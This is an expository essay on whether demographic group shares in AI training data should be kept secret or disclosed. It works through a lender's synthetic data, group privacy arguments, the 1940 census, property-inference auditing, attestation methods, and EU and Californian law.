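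### When one target serves both aims

Rebalancing synthetic data to a fixed public target, such as equal numbers of men and women or the share of men among all borrowers, can both improve fairness and hide the training data's demographic split. Matching the training data's own proportions can't do both, because it would reveal the 70% figure. Matching the affected population has the same problem if that population is the lender's own applicants.

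The lender also has to choose the common approval rate carefully when it closes the approval gap. If it released equal numbers of men and women and gave both the old overall rate of 44%, an outsider who knew the real approval rates could still work out the real 70% share of men. With a common rate of 40%, as in the "both" column, the outsider would get 50%. Closing the gap this way keeps the table at the same total variation distance from the real one, 0.2, as only balancing the sexes, because the lender can remove mostly approved men and add more approved women than it would for balance alone.

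The aims conflict when someone needs the true figures. If 30% of a hospital's patients have diabetes but 50% do in its synthetic data, a planner using that data would expect 5,000 diabetic patients in every 10,000 instead of 3,000. An auditor could still measure the lender's 20-point gap in a table with equal numbers, but not in one with equal rates. Neither table would show that the lender refused 2,100 women.

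The lender could let planners correct the 50/50 table by publishing weights of 1.4 for men and 0.6 for women. The weighted number of approvals would be 1.4 × 2,500 + 0.6 × 1,500 = 4,400, as in the real table. But multiplying the table's 50% share of men by 1.4 gives their real share, 70%, so the weights would reveal the split. Publishing only the correct total would also reveal it, because readers could calculate it from the 44% overall approval rate and the table's separate rates for men and women.

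## Whether group proportions should be secret or disclosed

The lender can hide its 70/30 split, with some drawbacks, but it is less clear that it should. Researchers on differential privacy usually hold that learning a fact about a population violates nobody's privacy. Writers on group privacy reply that such a fact can harm a group even if nobody identifies a single member. The lender may regard the split as a business secret, and a hospital may regard the proportions of its patients' diagnoses the same way. Applicants may answer that the public has a right to the figures because outsiders can't check for bias without them.

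### What the privacy defence covers

The defence, as in Dwork's example of Mary the smoker, is that the finding would have been the same without a given person's data. This is true of any one woman who applied to the lender. Women make up 30% of applicants with her record (3,000 of 10,000) and 29.99% without it (2,999 of 9,999), so her application made no difference to whatever a rival does with that figure.

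Treating every inference about a group as a violation of its members' privacy also looks unworkable. A study linking smoking to cancer would then violate the privacy of all smokers, including those who never took part, and medical research could hardly continue.

But the defence applies to one record at a time. Suppose the published figures lead to harm to all 3,000 women. The lender could truthfully tell each of them that her record didn't matter, yet it could not have produced the figures without the 3,000 records. The defence therefore gives a person a good reason not to fear taking part, but it does not show that the data holder is right to publish, and Dwork does not claim that it does.

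A group share can also reveal a probable fact about each member when outsiders already know who the members are. If neighbours can see who enters a small clinic and learn that 90% of its patients have HIV, they will conclude that anyone they recognise there probably has it. A new patient would face the same suspicion before the clinic had recorded anything about them, so by Dwork's test the patient's own record did no harm, but the clinic would still have good reason to keep the figure secret.

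### Privacy for groups

Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Brent Mittelstadt are among those who argue that privacy should cover groups as well as individuals. In *Open Data, Data Protection, and Group Privacy*, Floridi observes that people usually weigh the protection of individuals against the benefit to society, for example when deciding whether researchers may use patients' records. He thinks this leaves out the privacy of groups. *A Theory of Group Privacy* argues that targeting people through their group memberships can reduce their autonomy even if they remain anonymous.

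Mittelstadt (2017), in *From Individual to Group Privacy in Big Data Analytics*, focuses mainly on groups that software creates, whose members may not know they belong to them. He argues that the members share an interest in what information others create about the group and how those others act on it. He proposes balancing this interest against individual privacy and the benefits of the analysis, so it would not by itself rule out publishing group proportions.

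It is hard to say who would exercise such a right. Data-Pop Alliance, which works on data and development, objects that a group can enforce a right only if it has legal standing and someone to act for it. Many groups in large datasets, it says, have neither. The women who applied to the lender are such a group. They might also disagree with one another, since some would want the lender to publish its figures and others might worry about how people would use them.

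### The 1940 census

The US government's use of the 1940 census against Japanese Americans is the clearest support for the idea that tables can harm a group. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson reconstructed much of what happened. Seltzer and Anderson (2001), in *The Dark Side of Numbers*, distinguish three kinds of population data:

- *Macrodata* are totals for large areas, such as states or counties.
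- *Mesodata* are totals for areas small enough that officials can use them in operations on the ground.
- *Microdata* identify individuals, for example by name and address.

The same kind of figure can be either macrodata or mesodata. The number of people from a minority in a small village may be enough to find them, but the number in a large city is of little use for this until someone breaks it down by neighbourhood.

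The Census Bureau released its first special tabulation of people of Japanese ancestry two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. In January 1942 it gave military authorities on the West Coast counts by census tract, an area about the size of a neighbourhood. In late February it lent them a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to help remove Japanese Americans from their homes. It also provided maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each block. All of this help consisted of tabulations and expertise.

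The Census Bureau released individual records later and, as far as anyone has shown, in much smaller numbers. According to Scientific American's *Confirmed*, the Treasury Secretary asked in August 1943 for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area, and the bureau supplied them within seven days. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that the list had 79 names and was for a Secret Service investigation into possible threats to the president. The documents do not show similar releases for other parts of the country. Seltzer thought the quick reply suggested a well-used procedure, but this is an inference.

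Confidentiality law still protected individual records when the bureau handed over the tract counts. Congress suspended that protection only in late March 1942, after the bureau's director had lobbied for the change. Anderson and Seltzer, in *Discussion*, quote the census law of 1929, which prohibited publications that identified a person and any use of census information "to the detriment" of the people it concerned. The tabulations could comply with the rule about identification and still help the army find people. HeraldNet reports that in 2000 the bureau's director, Kenneth Prewitt, apologised and wrote that census tabulations were "directly implicated".

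The government might have carried out the removal without the census. Anderson and Seltzer quote a letter of November 1941 in which a presidential adviser asked for county figures on people of Japanese descent, because each district was already working hard to compile its own. The tabulations probably made the removal faster and more thorough rather than making it possible. Seltzer and Anderson argue more generally that safeguards such as withholding data may not prevent an abuse, but can reduce the harm by making it less efficient.

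This case is a good reason not to publish detailed local figures on a vulnerable group, but it gives little reason to hide the lender's overall split, since nobody can find an applicant's home from the fact that 30% of applicants are women. However, a synthetic table can contain mesodata too. If the lender's table had columns for ethnicity and postcode, a faithful synthetic copy would show where minority applicants lived, even though every row was artificial. Differential privacy would protect a single household in such a table much better than a neighbourhood.

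US census law still mainly protects individuals rather than groups. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* explains that the bureau may use its data only for statistical purposes, which include describing groups without identifying their members. Anderson and Seltzer want statistical agencies to treat small-area tables as a separate risk, and many agencies have special rules for them.

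The surest safeguard is not to collect the information. Shortly after the Second World War, the Dutch authorities removed religion from their census and population register. But disclosure can also serve a group's interests. Seltzer and Anderson note that advocates for some vulnerable groups have strongly supported more detailed counts, because programmes to redress past discrimination depend on them.

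### One estimate, two uses

Companies have commercial reasons to keep group proportions secret. Zhou and colleagues say that inferring a property of a dataset violates the owner's intellectual property, because good data are expensive to collect. Hu and Pang add that a company could use what it learns about a rival's data to design its advertising. For example, a competitor that discovered that only 30% of the lender's applicants were women might start a campaign aimed at women. This would hurt the lender but could well benefit the women, so the lender can't justify this kind of secrecy as protection for its applicants.

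Trade secret law gives the lender limited protection. Under the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets, a group share could qualify as a trade secret if it has commercial value because it is secret and the lender has taken reasonable steps to protect it. But the directive allows people to study and test a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a legal duty not to. A software company that counted the men in its synthetic table would probably not break trade secret law unless its contract with the lender forbade the counting.

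Hu and Pang also warn that an inferred share might expose unfairness in a model and lead to accusations of discrimination against its owner, a risk that is harder to sympathise with. Zhou and colleagues propose using the same estimate as a fairness audit, to check whether an owner trained a model on biased data. Because the method and the resulting number are identical, a defence that keeps rivals from estimating the share also keeps auditors from doing so.

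An auditor would compare the estimated share with a benchmark, such as the share of women among all loan applicants in the region. The auditor wouldn't need the owner's permission or access to the real records, which is the main advantage over an official inspection. The estimates can be off by several percentage points, so such an audit is better at finding large imbalances than at enforcing a precise limit.

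An owner can also cheat by steering its model to generate demographic groups in balanced proportions. Rivals and auditors who use the output to estimate the training data's proportions would both get the wrong answer, but only the auditors would be likely to reassure the public with it.

Even an accurate group share is weak evidence of fairness on its own. The lender's 30% may just be the share of women among its applicants. The approval rates within each group are more informative, and an auditor can estimate those too. An auditor that can test the classifier recommending approvals should also do so, because the classifier's decisions are what affect applicants. The public therefore has the strongest claim to the figures when a model helps make decisions about people, and that claim covers outcomes as well as group shares.

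### Proving a share without showing the data

Attestation might satisfy an auditor without giving rivals the exact group proportions. In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) describe and test three versions of a procedure that lets a model's owner prove a stated property of the training data to a verifier, such as a regulator or a customer, without revealing the data.

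In the first version, the owner gives the verifier the model's parameters but not the training records, and the verifier carries out property inference. The verifier trains shadow models on similar data with various group shares, then trains a classifier to recognise the required share from the parameters in a network's first layer. The table shows how often this classifier accepted honest owners of models that predict income from census data, when the researchers set it to accept 5% of models that did not meet the requirement. Except at 0% and 100%, any share within ten percentage points of the required one counted as meeting the requirement.

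| Required share of women | Honest owners accepted |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 100% | 100% |

The method works for extreme shares but is nearly useless for the shares a regulator would probably ask about. For example, an honest lender with 30% women would fail about three times in four.

A dishonest owner can also fool the classifier by making small changes to the model's first layer. Duddu and colleagues countered this by also training the classifier on altered models. In most tests on hand X-rays and citation networks, it then rejected nearly all the altered models. They conclude that the method is robust, but on the census data the classifier still accepted up to 35% of the altered models.

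The cryptographic version calculates the share exactly. The lender writes 1 for each man and 0 for each woman, then splits each value into two random-looking numbers that add up to it. The addition wraps around to zero at some large number. If that number is 1,000,000, the lender could split a 1 into 613,402 and 386,599, which add up to 1,000,001 and therefore count as 1. One server receives the first number and another receives the second, and neither can learn anything about the original value from its number alone.

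Each server then adds up its 10,000 numbers. Combining the two totals would give 7,000, the number of men, but the servers can check whether that number is within the required range without revealing it. The verifier receives only a yes or a no. The servers also train the model together on the split records, to prove that the model came from those data. The guarantee depends on the two servers following the procedure and not sharing what they hold.

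Checking the share this way adds little to the time and data transfer needed for training, which took 18 to 35 minutes and required the servers to exchange 229 to 1,438 gigabytes. These were very small networks, and training a modern image or language model this way would require vastly more of both. Duddu and colleagues also considered zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, and secure areas of a processor that can certify a computation. They judged that the natural ways of using these tools were either too inefficient or difficult to deploy.

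The third version combines the other two. Owners who fail the inference test can appeal by taking the cryptographic one, or the verifier can use the cryptographic test to spot-check those who pass. This saves money when the inference test is reliable. For a required share of 30% women, most honest owners would have to appeal, so the saving would be small.

Attestation can verify whether the records an owner submitted contain a particular share of a group, and whether a particular model was trained on those records, but not whether the records are true. If the lender relabelled 2,000 men as women before submitting its data, the servers would correctly confirm that 50% of the submitted records were labelled as women. The verifier also has to make sure the lender keeps using the tested model. The procedure does not address whether the required share is the right one or whether the model treats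 people fairly.

The verifier also learns something from each answer, such as that women make up between 20% and 40% of the records. With seven well-chosen yes-or-no questions, a verifier could find women's share to within one percentage point. A lender that wants to keep the share secret would therefore need to limit the number of questions as well as use the cryptography.

### What the law says

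Neither the EU's main laws on personal data and AI nor California's law on training data requires organisations to publish demographic group shares. These laws don't generally forbid it either.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. Its recitals, which are not binding, exclude anonymous information and treat the results of statistical processing as aggregate data, not personal data. The lender's 70% is therefore outside the regulation, although the lender needs a lawful basis to process the individual applications behind the figure. A share can still be personal data if the group is tiny. If only one person from a village applied, publishing a refusal rate of 100% for the village would disclose that person's refusal.

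Under the same recital on statistics, nobody should use such results to support decisions about particular people. This rule is close to the concern about groups, but it applies to data processed for statistical purposes and does not give groups a general right to privacy.

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for group representation, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so the software company's classifier would probably count as high-risk if it operated in the EU. Article 10 requires the training data to be sufficiently representative and to have suitable statistical properties for the people the system is intended to be used on. Providers must also look for harmful biases and take steps to correct them.

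The Act sets no percentage and does not require equal numbers. If women made up 45% of the people the classifier would assess, a training table with 30% women would need a justification, and one with 50% might need one too if the difference affected the results.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

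The amendment also widened the permission to use sensitive data for finding and correcting bias, which previously covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, but does not require them to look for bias. It specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as when a lender trains a new classifier on an old one's decisions. The National Law Review reported that European data protection authorities had recommended in January 2026 that sensitive data still be used for this purpose only when strictly necessary. The final text keeps that condition.

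Sensitive data here means categories such as ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex. The lender could therefore check for a gap between men and women under the ordinary rules, but would have to meet the conditions of Article 4a to check for ethnic bias. Among other things, it would have to restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once it had corrected the bias.

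The lender would also have to show that other data, including synthetic data, could not be used to measure the bias adequately. A synthetic table that reproduced ethnic shares and approval rates might be good enough, and then the lender could not rely on Article 4a to use the real records. A table with altered shares or rates might not be good enough, and someone would have to process the real records to make either table. The ban on access by other parties could also complicate attestation, because the article does not specify whether the ban covers a server that holds only half of each split value.

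Under the Act, information about high-risk training data goes mainly to the authorities. Providers must prepare technical documentation that lets regulators assess whether they comply. Public bodies that enforce anti-discrimination laws can obtain this documentation through the market surveillance authority when their work requires it. A regulator could therefore examine the lender's group shares without the lender publishing them, which provides some accountability while keeping the figures from rivals.

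Separately, the Act has required providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a sufficiently detailed **public summary of training content** since August 2025, following an official template. The Act's provision does not mention demographic groups.

**California's Assembly Bill 2013**, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems offered to the public there to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover, among other things, the data's sources, the approximate number of data points, whether they include personal information and whether the developer used synthetic data. A developer must therefore disclose that some of the data are about people, but not what proportion of those people are women. The lender's synthesizer would probably fall outside this law because the lender shares it with only one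 company, and outside the EU's summary requirement because it is not a general-purpose model.

Laws for particular industries can go much further. The US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires many lenders to report applicants' ethnicity, race and sex along with the decision on each application, and regulators publish the records after removing or modifying some details. If the lender's 10,000 applications had been for American mortgages, anyone could probably look up its 70/30 split and its approval gap.
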